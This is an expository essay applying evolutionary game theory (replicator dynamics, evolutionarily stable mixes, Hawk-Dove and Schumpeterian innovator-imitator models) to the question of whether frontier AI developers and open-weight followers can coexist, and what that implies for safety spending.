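# Whether frontier AI developers and open-weight imitators settle into a stable mix, and what that implies for safety investment

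## Population games, replicator dynamics and stable mixes

Frontier developers, of which Anthropic and OpenAI are the best known, train the most capable AI models and usually keep them on their own servers and sell access. Other companies, many of them Chinese, release nearly equal models some months later for anyone to download. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the gap at about three months. On 3 December 2026, the strongest downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a benchmark score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Downloadable models are also cheaper. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best of them trails the leading closed model by three index points at 60% of the price, and in the ranking for 1 September, closed models take the top four places and downloadable models the next four.

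Nobody knows whether frontier developers and followers (developers that reach a capability level after a frontier developer has shown it) can both last. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the developer has to earn that back from customers who could wait a few months and pay less. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting fear that models will become a commodity and frontier labs will lose their margins. But followers need a frontier developer to follow, and in an industry made up entirely of followers, a company would be tempted to be the one that pushes ahead. Evolutionary game theory gives exact conditions under which one kind of player drives out the other, and under which both persist in fixed proportions.

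An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numerical parameters that result from training, anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", but this is usually wrong because the release leaves out the training data and the training pipeline. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe that the standard open-source definition requires. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. From the day of release, the company cannot see who uses the model, stop users from removing the safeguards, or make anyone install a fix. Some of the paper's authors work at Z.AI, which itself releases open models. Open-weight developers are mostly followers at present, but frontier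 developers can release open models too, as OpenAI did with two in August 2025.

### Shares and payoffs

*Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics* (Sandholm, 2015) defines a population game as one with a large number of small, anonymous players. Each player picks a strategy from a short list, and its payoff depends on its own choice and on the share of the population that has made each choice, but not on which players made it. Sandholm's running example is commuting, where the time a route takes depends on how many other drivers are on it.

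With two strategies, the share x of players using strategy 1 describes the whole population, because the remaining 1 − x use strategy 2. At a given x, the two strategies earn u₁ and u₂ respectively. If strategy 1 is "train at the frontier" and strategy 2 is "follow", u₁ might depend on x because a lone frontier developer serves every customer who insists on the best model, while twenty have to split those customers.

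The simplest population games come from a table. Players meet in random pairs, and each earns an amount that depends on the two choices:

| | Rival plays 1 | Rival plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm plays 1** | a | b |
| **Firm plays 2** | c | d |

A firm playing strategy 1 meets another firm playing 1 with probability x, so on average it earns u₁ = ax + b(1 − x). A firm playing strategy 2 earns u₂ = cx + d(1 − x). These averages are the same if every firm competes once with every other instead of being paired at random. The payoff table makes both payoffs linear in x. Sandholm considers this needlessly restrictive for modelling a large population, but it keeps the algebra short.

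### The replicator equation

The standard rule for how the shares move is the replicator equation. For two strategies it is

x′ = x(1 − x)(u₁ − u₂)

where x′ is the speed at which x changes. The last factor is the payoff gap. It sets the direction, because strategy 1 spreads when it earns more and shrinks when it earns less, and a wider gap means faster movement. The factor x is there because a strategy spreads from those who already use it, so a rare strategy spreads slowly however well it pays. The factor 1 − x is there because only users of strategy 2 can convert, and near the end few of them remain. The product x(1 − x) peaks when the population is split in half and is zero at both ends. It follows that a strategy nobody uses never appears by itself, even if it would earn a fortune.

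Taylor and Jonker published the replicator equation in 1978 to describe natural selection, with payoffs representing births and deaths. According to *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics* (2010), economists first adopted the equation with its biological interpretation and recognised only in the 1990s that it also describes people copying one another.

The copying rule is called pairwise proportional imitation. From time to time, a firm reviews its strategy by looking at one randomly chosen rival. If the rival uses the other strategy and earns more, the firm switches with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. Suppose strategy 1 earns more. The reviewing firm uses strategy 2 with probability 1 − x, the rival uses strategy 1 with probability x, and the firm then switches with a probability proportional to u₁ − u₂. The product of these three probabilities is proportional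 to x(1 − x)(u₁ − u₂), the right-hand side of the replicator equation. Firms on strategy 1 don't switch, because any rival on strategy 2 earns less. With many firms, the randomness of individual draws averages out and x follows a smooth curve.

Helbing derives the equation from pair encounters of this kind in *Microscopic Foundation of Stochastic Game Dynamical Equations*. Schlag gives a reason to behave this way in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*. He considers players with little memory who each see one other player's result between choices, and looks for rules that raise expected payoffs whatever the underlying odds. Copying a better performer with a probability proportional to how much better it did beats every other rule with that property.

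This approach assumes inertia (firms reconsider only occasionally), myopia (they react to current payoffs and do not forecast), and a population large enough for the averaging to work. AI developers fit none of these assumptions well. They plan data centres years ahead, and only a few of them are important. The replicator equation is therefore best treated as a first approximation. Sandholm notes that in games with only two strategies, any rule under which strategies with higher payoffs tend to grow must push the population in the same direction, because there is only one line to move along. The details of the rule then affect the speed, but they matter much more with three or more strategies.

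"Imitation" has two senses here. In the dynamics, a firm imitates a *strategy* when it sees that a rival's way of doing business pays better and adopts it. In the economics of innovation, an imitator copies *products*, or at least lives off established technology. *Diversity in Schumpeterian Games* (Falniowski and Pliś, 2025) uses the word for firms that refrain from innovating, one of the two strategies in its game. A follower that looks at a frontier developer's revenue and decides to pay for frontier training itself is imitating in the first sense, but it stops being an imitator in the second. It is clearer to call movement between strategies "switching" and keep "imitator" for the kind of firm.

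### What counts as stable

A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no player could earn more by changing its own strategy alone. If both strategies are in use at such a state, they must earn the same, because otherwise some player would gain by switching. This condition is too weak to show whether a state will last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives an example with a = 2 and b = c = d = 1. Suppose everyone plays strategy 2 and earns 1. A lone deviant to strategy 1 also earns 1, so nobody gains by deviating and the state is a Nash equilibrium. But the deviant does no worse than anyone else, and two deviants who meet earn 2 each. In the replicator equation the payoff gap is u₁ − u₂ = x, which is positive for any x above zero, so even a tiny group of deviants eventually takes over.

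Maynard Smith and Price closed this gap in 1973 with the idea of evolutionary stability. Let p be the mix under test and y any other mix. Then p is an evolutionarily stable state (ESS) if two things hold:

- In a population at p, a group of players mixed as in y earns no more on average than the incumbents.
- If the group earns exactly as much there, then in a population at y, players mixed as in p earn more than players mixed as in y.

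Equivalently, an ESS has a threshold size below which any group of deviants, whatever its composition, earns less than the incumbents. Under the replicator equation, a population that starts close to an ESS returns to it. Maynard Smith and Price had in mind individuals who each randomise between strategies. Sandholm reads the same conditions as describing a population in which each member plays one strategy. This reading fits companies, because a stable mix can contain 30% frontier developers without any single firm mixing strategies.

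An ESS withstands a change in the shares when a, b, c and d stay constant. The definition does not guarantee stability if these payoffs change.

### Four possible outcomes

For a two-by-two table, everything follows from the payoff gap:

u₁ − u₂ = (a − c)x + (b − d)(1 − x)

This is a straight line in x, so its values at the two ends settle the matter. Near x = 0 almost everyone plays strategy 2, and the gap is b − d: what a rare user of strategy 1 gains over the crowd. Near x = 1 almost everyone plays strategy 1, and a rare user of strategy 2 gains c − a. Leaving ties aside, there are four combinations, which Falniowski and Pliś set out as a theorem:

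| Strategy 1 pays when rare? | Strategy 2 pays when rare? | Condition | Where the population ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | a > c, b > d | Everyone plays 1 |
| No | Yes | a < c, b < d | Everyone plays 2 |
| No | No | a > c, b < d | Everyone plays 1 if x starts above p, everyone plays 2 if it starts below |
| Yes | Yes | a < c, b > d | Both persist, with share p playing 1 |

The p in the table is the share at which the two strategies earn the same:

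p = (b − d) / [(b − d) + (c − a)]

Coexistence therefore needs each strategy to do better than the other when it is rare. Game theorists call this an anti-coordination game, since each player does better by doing what others are not doing. The numerator of p is strategy 1's advantage when rare, and the denominator, K, is the sum of both strategies' advantages when rare, so the strategy that gains more from being rare ends up more common. The replicator equation becomes x′ = Kx(1 − x)(p − x). From any start at which both strategies are present, the share x rises if it is below p and falls if it is above p. The mix p is also an ESS, because against a population at y it earns a higher payoff than the mix y by K(p − y)², which is positive for every y other than p.

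For AI developers, the theory's prediction depends on whether being at the frontier has the higher payoff when nearly everyone else follows (b > d), and whether following has the higher payoff when nearly everyone else is at the frontier (c > a).

### Hawk-Dove

The classic example of coexistence is Hawk-Dove, from the same 1973 work by Maynard Smith and Price. Two animals contest a resource worth V. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and a Dove retreats as soon as the other attacks. Two Doves share the resource and get V/2 each. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets V and the Dove gets nothing. When two Hawks fight, each is equally likely to win V or lose C through injury, for an average of (V − C)/2. If C is greater than V, a lone Hawk among Doves gets V while they get V/2, and a lone Dove among Hawks gets zero while they average less than zero. Each strategy therefore does better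 than the other when it is rare, and the formula for p gives a stable Hawk share of V/C.

Sandholm sets V = 2 and C = 4. A Hawk then earns −1 against a Hawk and 2 against a Dove, while a Dove earns 0 against a Hawk and 1 against a Dove. The stable share of Hawks is one half. When Hawks are a share x of the population, a Hawk's payoff minus a Dove's is 1 − 2x. At 10% Hawks, a Hawk earns 1.7 and a Dove 0.9, so the share of Hawks grows. At 90%, a Hawk earns −0.7 and a Dove 0.1, and the share shrinks as fast as it grows at 10%.

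This convergence depends on the population adjusting in small steps. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024) find in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* that pairwise proportional imitation with large jumps can converge, fail to converge, or become chaotic. In the Hawk-Dove example, suppose the share of Hawks, x, changes each period by 5 times x(1 − x)(1 − 2x). Starting at 40%, it goes to 64%, then 32%, 71% and 28%, and then keeps swinging between about 28% and 72%, because too many players respond to the same payoff gap at once and overshoot. A step of 5 is extreme (roughly, several rounds of switching before anyone looks at fresh payoffs), and in this game a population near the stable mix still returns to it with any step below 4. But *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (2024) proves that in any two-by-two anti-coordination game,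 a slight modification of the imitation rule is enough to produce chaos. Companies that change course once per training run or funding round do not adjust smoothly, so "both strategies persist" is a safer prediction for them than "the shares come to rest at p".

### Stable does not mean good

Evolutionary stability depends on whether individuals gain by deviating, so a stable population can earn less in total than an unstable one. At the stable mix in Sandholm's Hawk-Dove game, every animal earns 0.5 on average, whereas in a population of only Doves every animal would earn 1. The average payoff at Hawk share x is 1 − 2x², so it falls as the share of Hawks rises. But the all-Dove population cannot last, because the first Hawk to arrive earns 2. The problem is more severe in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does. Defection therefore takes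 over from any start that includes a few defectors, and everyone ends up earning less than they would under universal cooperation.

The payoffs a, b, c and d measure only what the players earn, so harm to anyone else counts only if it reduces a player's earnings through a lost customer, a fine or a lawsuit. A population of AI developers could therefore be in a stable mix in which every one of them spends too little on safety.

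## When innovating and non-innovating firms coexist

The payoffs to innovating and non-innovating firms depend on how an innovation affects the businesses around it. The usual starting point is the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who in 1942 described capitalism as a process of "creative destruction", in which new products and methods continually destroy part of what came before. Schumpeter (1950), in *Creative Destruction*, gives the example of neighbourhood shops that compete on service and atmosphere. Another shop of the same type hurts them a little, but a department store or supermarket can put them out of business. Schumpeter thought economists paid far too much attention to the first threat and too little to the second.

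In 1992 Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt built a mathematical model of creative destruction, which earned them half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2025) summarises it, when a better product enters the market, the companies selling older products lose out. A stable mix is possible only if older products sometimes survive. Old and new products often do sell side by side, and Falniowski and Pliś studied when this happens.

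Falniowski and Pliś developed their game from an unpublished conference paper, Andersen's *Bridging the gap between Schumpeterian competition and evolutionary game theory* (2007). Andersen started from the Nelson-Winter model, in which firms look for better techniques by doing research or by copying. He argued that the model is poorly suited to strategies whose payoff depends on how many other firms use them, and that evolutionary game theory could help. He recast the competition as a modified Hawk-Dove game, added "routinists", "complementors" and "mixers" to the innovators and imitators, and proved that several of these strategies can coexist. Falniowski and Pliś reduce the strategies to two and derive the payoffs from what consumers like about the new and old products.

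### What consumers value in each product

Falniowski and Pliś measure the diversity of a set of products by the products' attributes, using a method that Nehring and Puppe published in 2002. An attribute can be anything about a product, such as its material, colour or use. Each consumer gives each attribute a value between 0 and 1, and the attribute's weight is the average of these values. The diversity of the set is the total weight of the attributes that at least one product in it has, with each attribute counted once however many products share it.

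Formally, an attribute is the set of products that have it, so two products allow three possible attributes: what only the old one offers, what only the new one offers, and what both offer. Suppose two AI models can both hold a conversation (weight 0.9), only the new one can finish a day-long programming task (0.6), and only the old one runs on a laptop (0.2). The old model's diversity is 1.1, the new model's is 1.5, and their combined diversity is 1.7. Replacing the old model with the new one raises diversity by 0.4, which is the 0.6 that consumers gain minus the 0.2 they lose. Falniowski and Pliś call an innovation "relevant" if the gain is larger than the loss, and their game covers only relevant innovations.

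They then turn the weights into money with four parameters:

- V is the value of the market when only the old product is on sale.
- α is the value that the new product adds. With both products on sale, the market is worth V + α. The more weight consumers put on what only the new product offers, the larger α is.
- β is the value that stays with the old product, because the new one lacks something that consumers want. If the old product disappears, the market is worth V + α − β.
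- C is the cost of innovating, which each innovator pays in full.

Falniowski and Pliś assume that α is greater than β, so a market with only the new product is worth more than a market with only the old one. They say that more weight means more money, but not how much money a weight of 0.6 represents. A consumer survey could therefore rank innovations by α, but it could not supply the numbers the rest of the model needs.

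### The payoff table

Firms meet in pairs, and each either innovates or refrains. If both refrain, they split the old market and earn V/2 each. If both innovate, the old product is gone, so they split V + α − β, and each pays C. If only one innovates, it takes V + α − β and pays C, while the other keeps β.

| | Rival innovates | Rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm innovates** | (V + α − β)/2 − C | V + α − β − C |
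| **Firm refrains** | β | V/2 |

The economic model's strongest assumption is that when only one firm innovates, the other keeps only the value of what the new product lacks. The innovator gets the value of everything both products can do. In the example of the two AI models, the old one would earn something from people who want to run it on a laptop and nothing from people who just want to chat. A real company would cut its price to keep some of the chat users, but the economic model doesn't include prices.

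This game resembles Hawk-Dove, with innovators as the Hawks, but it differs in three ways. A firm that doesn't innovate still gets β when its rival does, whereas a Dove that meets a Hawk gets nothing. An innovator pays C whatever its rival does, while a Hawk risks injury only against another Hawk. Innovation also enlarges the market the firms compete for, whereas the animals in Hawk-Dove fight over a fixed resource.

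### The two conditions for coexistence

Both kinds of firm persist if each does better than the other when it is rare. When nearly everyone innovates, refraining has to be the better choice, so β must exceed (V + α − β)/2 − C. Rearranged, this is

V/2 + (α − β)/2 < β + C

The left side is what one more innovator would take in, which is half of a market where only the new product is sold. The right side is that firm's cost of innovating, which is the price of the innovation plus the β it could have earned by keeping the old product. If this condition fails but a lone innovator would still profit, every firm ends up innovating.

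When nearly everyone refrains, innovating has to be the better choice, so V + α − β − C must exceed V/2. Rearranged, this is

V/2 + α > β + C

A lone innovator wins its rival's half of the old market and adds α, but it leaves β with the rival and pays C. If C is too high even for a lone innovator, nobody innovates.

Together, the conditions require β + C to lie between V/2 + (α − β)/2 and V/2 + α, a range of width (α + β)/2. The more the two products differ in what they offer, the wider the range of costs at which both survive, and if they do not differ, the width is zero. This algebra supports Falniowski and Pliś's argument that product differences are the reason old and new can share a market.

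However, the two kinds of firm can coexist even if the old product has no special appeal. With V = 8, α = 4, β = 0 and C = 7, for example, the new product does everything the old one does. When two innovators meet, each loses 1, while a non-innovator that meets an innovator earns 0. The formula below gives a stable mix of half innovators and half non-innovators. The obsolete product survives because innovating would earn less than refraining if there were more innovators, but it sells only where no innovator competes.

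### The share of innovators

The general formula for the stable share, p, uses each strategy's advantage when it is rare. For innovating, this is V/2 + α − β − C. For refraining, it is β + C − (V + α − β)/2. When these are added, V and C cancel and (α + β)/2 remains. The stable share of innovators is therefore

x* = [V + 2(α − β − C)] / (α + β)

Falniowski and Pliś call this mix the Schumpeterian state. It is evolutionarily stable, and any population with both kinds of firm approaches it under the replicator equation or any other rule that shifts firms only towards the strategy with the higher payoff.

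The choice of rule does matter for how innovation begins, since the replicator equation cannot introduce a strategy that nobody uses. Falniowski and Pliś also mention the Smith dynamics, from a 1984 traffic model, in which firms compare their own payoff with what they would earn from every other strategy, including unused ones. A population without innovators would then produce some as soon as innovating looked profitable. But this requires a firm that can tell what an innovation will earn before anyone has tried it. In his earlier book *The Theory of Economic Development*, Schumpeter argues that this step takes a leader, while a manager is enough once everyone can see the results.

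Schumpeter also insisted that capitalism can never be stationary, which fits poorly with a resting point. Fagerberg's *A Layman's Guide to Evolutionary Economics* (2002) leaves out evolutionary game theory because that theory, like conventional economics, concentrates on equilibria and their stability, and he wanted to cover qualitative change over historical time. Falniowski and Pliś suggest treating growth as an endless sequence of Schumpeterian games, each about one innovation. That is a reasonable answer if the mix of firms has time to settle before the next innovation changes the payoffs.

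### A worked example

Falniowski and Pliś use V = 8, α = 4, β = 2 and C = 4. If both firms innovate, they share a market worth 10 and pay 4 each, so each earns 1. If only one innovates, it takes the whole 10 and pays 4, so it earns 6 and its rival earns 2. If neither innovates, each earns 4.

| | Rival innovates | Rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm innovates** | 1 | 6 |
| **Firm refrains** | 2 | 4 |

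Both conditions hold, because 2 is more than 1 and 6 is more than 4. A firm gains 2 by innovating when innovators are rare and 1 by refraining when non-innovators are rare, so the stable share of innovators is 2/(2 + 1), or two thirds.

Before subtracting the cost of innovating, an innovating firm earns 6 − 3x more than a non-innovating one, where x is the share of firms that innovate. This gain falls from 6 for the first innovator to 3 for the last. If innovating costs 4, firms keep switching to it until the gain has fallen to 4, at x = 2/3. Every firm would innovate if the cost were below 3, and none would if it were above 6.

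At the stable mix, every firm earns about 2.67, whether or not it innovates, compared with 4 if no firm innovated. Innovation raises average revenue per firm from 4 to 5.33, but two thirds of the firms pay 4 to innovate. Averaged across all firms, that cost is about 2.67, twice the extra revenue. Part of the waste is duplication, because two innovators who meet have both paid for the same new product. As with the all-Dove population, a market with no innovators would not last, because the first firm to innovate would earn 6.

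Innovation may still be good for society. The payoffs leave out whatever consumers gain beyond the price they pay, and in the stable mix most consumers can buy a product that did not exist before.

Firms do not always lose from innovation, either. A firm that does not innovate earns V/2 when it meets another non-innovator and β when it meets an innovator. Its average payoff at the stable mix is therefore V/2 − x*(V/2 − β), and innovators earn the same. If β is larger than V/2, this is more than the V/2 each firm would earn if none innovated. For example, with V = 8, α = 6, β = 5 and C = 3, about 36% of firms innovate and every firm earns about 4.36 on average. The old product then has such a strong niche that its maker earns more when it meets an innovator than when it meets another firm selling the same product.

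### What changes the share of innovators

Starting from the worked example, raising one parameter at a time by one unit gives the following results.

| Change | Share of innovators | Earnings per firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 2.67 |
| α from 4 to 5 | 86% | 2.29 |
| β from 2 to 3 | 29% | 3.71 |
| C from 4 to 5 | 33% | 3.33 |
| V from 8 to 9 | 83% | 2.42 |

A higher α means more innovators, because all of the extra value goes to firms that sell the new product. A higher β means fewer, and its effect here is stronger than α's because it moves money from a lone innovator to its rival. A higher C also discourages innovation. A higher V encourages it, because an innovator can take a larger old market from a rival that doesn't innovate.

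Falniowski and Pliś prove that the directions for α and β hold whenever the two conditions are met, and the directions for C and V follow directly from the formula for x*. They conclude that the more an innovation adds to diversity, the more firms will innovate, and that a sufficiently valuable innovation can make up for a high cost. They have environmental technologies in mind. In their view, governments can influence V and C through technology policy, while α and β depend mostly on how well firms understand their customers' needs.

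The last column shows that each change that attracts more innovators also lowers what firms earn, even an increase in V, which makes the whole market larger. Raising the cost of innovating from 4 to 5 leaves every firm better off, including innovators, because both kinds of firm earn the same at the stable mix and non-innovators earn more when they meet fewer innovators. The higher cost drives some firms out of innovation, so the remaining innovators have fewer rivals to split the new market with, which more than offsets the increase. This effect requires β to be less than V/2 and the cost to stay within the range where both kinds of firm exist. At a cost below 3, every firm innovates, and a small increase in cost only reduces their earnings.

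A safety requirement that applied only to innovators would work like an increase in C. In this model, it would reduce the number of innovators but would not leave the remaining ones poorer.

### Firms that innovate only in response

A well-known third strategy in Hawk-Dove, the Retaliator, behaves like a Dove until the other animal attacks and then fights like a Hawk. Falniowski and Pliś add a retaliator to their game and find that the population then settles into the mix of innovators and non-innovators only if it starts near that mix. From some other starting points, innovators die out.

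The worked example shows how this can happen. Suppose a retaliating firm keeps the old product as long as its rival does, and innovates if its rival innovates. The payoffs are then:

| | Rival innovates | Rival refrains | Rival retaliates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm innovates** | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| **Firm refrains** | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| **Firm retaliates** | 1 | 4 | 4 |

In the original mix, with two thirds of firms innovating and one third refraining, a retaliator earns 2 on average while everyone else earns 2.67. A small group of retaliators therefore disappears, and the mix recovers. If instead 80% of firms are retaliators, 10% innovate and 10% refrain, an innovator earns only 1.5, because it nearly always meets a firm that matches it. Refrainers earn 3.8 and retaliators 3.7. Under the replicator equation, innovators vanish and the population ends up with about 88% retaliators and 12% refrainers.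 Every firm then earns 4, compared with 2.67 in the original mix.

This outcome is fragile. Without innovators, retaliating and refraining yield the same payoff, so the shares of firms doing each can drift. If chance pushes the share that simply refrain above 60%, a lone innovator earns more than 4 and innovation starts again.

Schumpeter observed that the mere threat of competition disciplines a company, so a firm alone in its field may still behave as if it had rivals. Here the threat slows progress instead, because potential innovators know that rivals would match them. An AI developer that would train a frontier model only if a competitor did is a retaliator in this sense. An industry with many retaliators could have a very different future from one with few, even if costs and customers were the same.

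### Interchangeable firms and fixed roles

The Schumpeterian state also depends on all firms belonging to one population, in which any firm could take either role. *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* tested how much this matters in a laboratory experiment. People played Hawk-Dove in continuous time, accumulating payoffs throughout each 120-second period. When they were matched within a single population, play came close to the stable mix predicted by theory. When the same people played as two separate populations with the same payoffs, play moved clearly towards one side playing Hawk and the other Dove, and the Hawks earned far more.

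Small differences between two groups reinforce themselves if each group meets only the other. In the worked example, suppose that slightly more than two thirds of group A innovate. Refraining is then more profitable for group B, and as its members stop innovating, innovation becomes even more profitable for group A. Eventually everyone in A innovates and earns 6, while everyone in B refrains and earns 2. The average is 4, compared with 2.67 in the mixed population, because two firms that meet never both pay for the same innovation.

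Differences in cost also lead to fixed roles. If innovating costs some firms 3 and others 5, the lower-cost firms will innovate first, and the others may never find it worthwhile.

AI developers fall somewhere between these cases. Many of the followers are Chinese companies with less access to advanced chips than their American rivals, so their costs differ, and a follower cannot become a frontier developer just by deciding to. But frontier developers also compete fiercely with one another, as do followers, and the two-group experiment did not include competition within groups. Stable roles seem more likely than firms continually trading places, but the evidence is only suggestive because the experiment involved people playing short games for points.

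### Imitators that do not copy

The "imitators" in Falniowski and Pliś's game copy nothing and keep making the old product at no extra cost, which is an unusual use of the word. In Schumpeter's theory, imitators sell the new product. As Fagerberg explains it, their "swarming" makes the new industry grow quickly for a while, and the innovator's extra profit disappears once enough of them have entered the market. *The Theory of Economic Development* makes the same point about an economy without markets, where the special gain from an innovation ends because others need only repeat what somebody has already done. Andersen listed imitators and routinists as separate strategies, and going by the names, Falniowski and Pliś's "imitators" are routinists.

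This description better fits firms that keep using an old model after a new one comes out, such as a hosting company that sells cheap access to last year's downloadable model. Open-weight developers do not fit it, because they spend heavily to train new models and within months offer much of what the frontier models offer.

The model's predictions depend on whether the non-innovating firm keeps the old product or copies the new one. A firm that keeps the old product earns β against an innovator however large α is, while a firm that copies takes part of α and so earns more as α grows. The finding that more valuable innovations attract more innovators depends on innovators receiving all of α. If a fraction of α goes to the rival instead and the rest of the payoff table stays the same, the finding is guaranteed to hold only when that fraction is no more than half. Above half, a more valuable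 innovation can reduce the share of innovators.

β does describe something real about open-weight models. Some customers want to run a model on their own machines, modify it, or keep their data away from an outside company, and a closed model cannot give them this however capable it is. Such customers could support open-weight developers even if the followers never caught up. By the logic of the model, the size of this group matters a great deal, because in the worked example a one-unit change in β moves the share of innovators more than the same change in any other parameter. One detail works differently for AI, though. Falniowski and Pliś assume that the old product vanishes when both firms innovate, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release. The customers who prefer it can keep using it, though possibly without paying any developer.

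No one has estimated V, α, β or C for AI. Falniowski and Pliś point out that outsiders can usually see only what share of firms innovate, and they suggest inferring costs and profits from that share. In their example, a share of two thirds implies a cost of 4 if the other three parameters are known. They aren't known for AI, and the calculation would also have to assume that the industry has already settled into its stable mix.

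The formula for x* therefore carries over to AI less well than the test of whether each strategy is profitable when it is rare. But a follower's payoff in that test has to include both the gains and the costs of copying.

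## When firms that copy can live alongside firms that innovate

A firm that copies depends on other firms to innovate, so copying becomes less rewarding as it spreads. This can hold the two kinds of firm in balance, depending on how much of an innovation's value the copier gets and how much revenue the innovator loses. In the worked example of the Schumpeterian game, by contrast, non-innovating firms earned most when nobody innovated, because they kept their old product and customers. A firm that lives by copying would have nothing to sell in that situation.

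### Copying decisions in a changing market

In 1980, the economist John Conlisk published a model of "costly optimizers" and "cheap imitators". Conditions change unpredictably from one period to the next. An optimizer pays to work out the best decision every time. An imitator saves that cost by doing what others did recently, so its decisions are always slightly out of date. It loses little by this when the others are optimizers, because their recent decisions are still nearly right, but it loses more when the others are imitators, because their decisions were already out of date when they made them. Both kinds survive if the cost of optimizing falls between these two losses.

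This coexistence requires conditions to keep changing. In *Innovate or imitate*, Hommes and Zeppini (2014) point out that without random shocks Conlisk's population would end up consisting entirely of imitators, because an old decision would stay right forever. They note that the same is true of the later model in Sethi and Franke's *Behavioural Heterogeneity under Evolutionary Pressure* (1995), where some producers pay for accurate forecasts and others use a free rule of thumb.

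Conlisk's imitators do well because they avoid the cost of optimizing. Schipper (2002) found in *Imitators and Optimizers in Cournot Oligopoly* that imitators can earn more than optimizers even when optimizing is free. In his model, a few firms decide how much of the same good to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Optimizers choose the most profitable response to what their rivals last produced. Imitators copy the output of whichever firm earned the most, and every firm occasionally makes a mistake.

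Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. Two firms that each produce 4 earn 16 apiece, and neither could earn more by changing its output alone. If one of them is an imitator that produces 6 by mistake, it earns more than its rival, so it keeps producing 6. The optimizer always chooses the best response to its rival's output, so it cuts its own to 3 and earns 9, while the imitator earns 18.

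According to *Imitators and Optimizers in a Changing Environment*, however, the optimizer does better if shocks are large or if the firms' choices have little effect on each other. AI developers face large shocks but also affect one another strongly, so it is hard to say whether imitators or optimizers would do better among them.

### Copying technology when prices respond

Conlisk's and Schipper's imitators copy decisions, while Hommes and Zeppini's copy technology. In their model, many firms make an identical good and sell it at the market price. Innovators pay a fixed amount for a method that lowers their production costs for one period, while imitators use the publicly available method for free.

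Changes in price keep innovators and imitators in balance. Innovators produce more, so the price falls as their share grows. A low price hurts innovators more than imitators because innovators sell more and have a fixed cost to recover. In one of the paper's settings, innovating costs 1 and lets a firm supply about 2.7 times as much at any given price. If almost no firms innovate, the price is 1.26, and a lone innovator earns 1.16 while imitators earn 0.79. If almost all firms innovate, the price is 0.90, and innovators earn 0.11 while a lone imitator earns 0.41. Each strategy earns more than the other when it is rare, which coexistence requires in a two-by-two game.

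In this setting, innovators and imitators earn equal profits when about 34% of firms innovate, but the share settles at 43%. It settles higher because firms choose based on last period's profits and sometimes choose wrongly, which pulls the share towards one half. If firms respond more sharply to profit differences, the industry keeps alternating between mostly innovators and mostly imitators. Hommes and Zeppini also find that the share settles if most firms keep their strategy each period without reconsidering it. At intermediate levels of inertia, the swings are smaller but can become chaotic.

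More effective innovation does not always attract more innovators. It makes each innovator more productive, but it also lowers the price, and beyond a certain point the lower price matters more.

In a longer version of the model, each period's innovations add to the technology that everyone can use, while existing knowledge loses value at a constant rate. If the additions are smaller than this loss, the price rises without limit and sales shrink to nothing. Hommes and Zeppini call this market breakdown and give the example of the craft trades that once furnished aristocratic houses. If the additions equal the loss, technology stops improving and the price levels off. If they exceed it, technology improves indefinitely and the price falls towards zero.

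The balanced case needs few innovators. Their share equals the rate at which knowledge loses value divided by the rate at which it would grow if every firm innovated. With rates of 0.01 and 0.2, for example, innovators make up 5% of firms.

When technology keeps improving, the share of innovators depends on how customers react to lower prices. If a 1% price cut raises sales by more than 1%, customers spend more in total, and more and more firms innovate. If sales rise by less than 1%, fewer and fewer firms innovate, though technology still improves.

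Hommes and Zeppini compared simulations with price and output data for American car tyres and for solar modules. They used the same settings for both, except that a 1% price cut raised sales by 0.9% for tyres and 1.1% for solar modules. The simulated tyre price levelled off and innovators fell to 5% of firms, whereas the simulated solar price kept falling and nearly all firms eventually innovated. Both simulations roughly resembled the historical data. But Hommes and Zeppini had no figures on how many solar firms actually innovated, and many other models could also produce a falling price. They call the comparison an illustration rather than a full test.

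The model also leaves out what frontier AI developers fear most, which is a follower that offers nearly the same AI model for less money. Such a follower hurts innovators by pushing the market price down. The imitators in the model help innovators, because a less productive rival leaves the price higher.

### Imitators as predators

Cerqueti, Tramontana and Ventura (2014), in *On the coexistence of innovators and imitators*, include this harm. They treat the two kinds of firm like two animal species. Firms do not switch strategies; they enter the market as one kind or the other once demand for their product is high enough, and some leave. Imitators pay less to enter and take part of the innovators' income. With N innovators and M imitators, the growth rates of the two groups are

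innovators: r − sN − fM

imitators: g + hN − kM

Here r and g are the rates at which each group would grow if both kinds of firm were very scarce. Crowding within each group slows its growth, by s for innovators and k for imitators, and f measures how much imitators harm innovators. The effect of innovators on imitators is h. If h is positive, imitators benefit from having more innovators around, as predators benefit from more prey. If h is negative, the two groups compete, for instance because patents are strong or new products make copies obsolete.

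Coexistence again depends on whether each group can grow when it is rare. Innovators on their own would settle at r/s firms, and imitators can enter that market if g + h(r/s) is positive. If g is positive, imitators on their own would settle at g/k firms, and innovators can enter that market if r is greater than f(g/k).

For predatory imitators, the possible outcomes depend on the sign of g. If g is negative, imitators cannot survive without innovators. They start to disappear as innovators become scarce, so they cannot drive innovators out, and the market ends up with either both kinds of firm or only innovators. If g is positive, imitators can survive on their own, and the market ends up with either both kinds or only imitators. An earlier version of the paper, *On the dynamics of innovators and imitators* (2012), found that coexistence was the only stable outcome for predatory imitators.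 In the competing-species version, all the outcomes of a two-by-two game are possible, including one in which the group that survives depends on the initial numbers.

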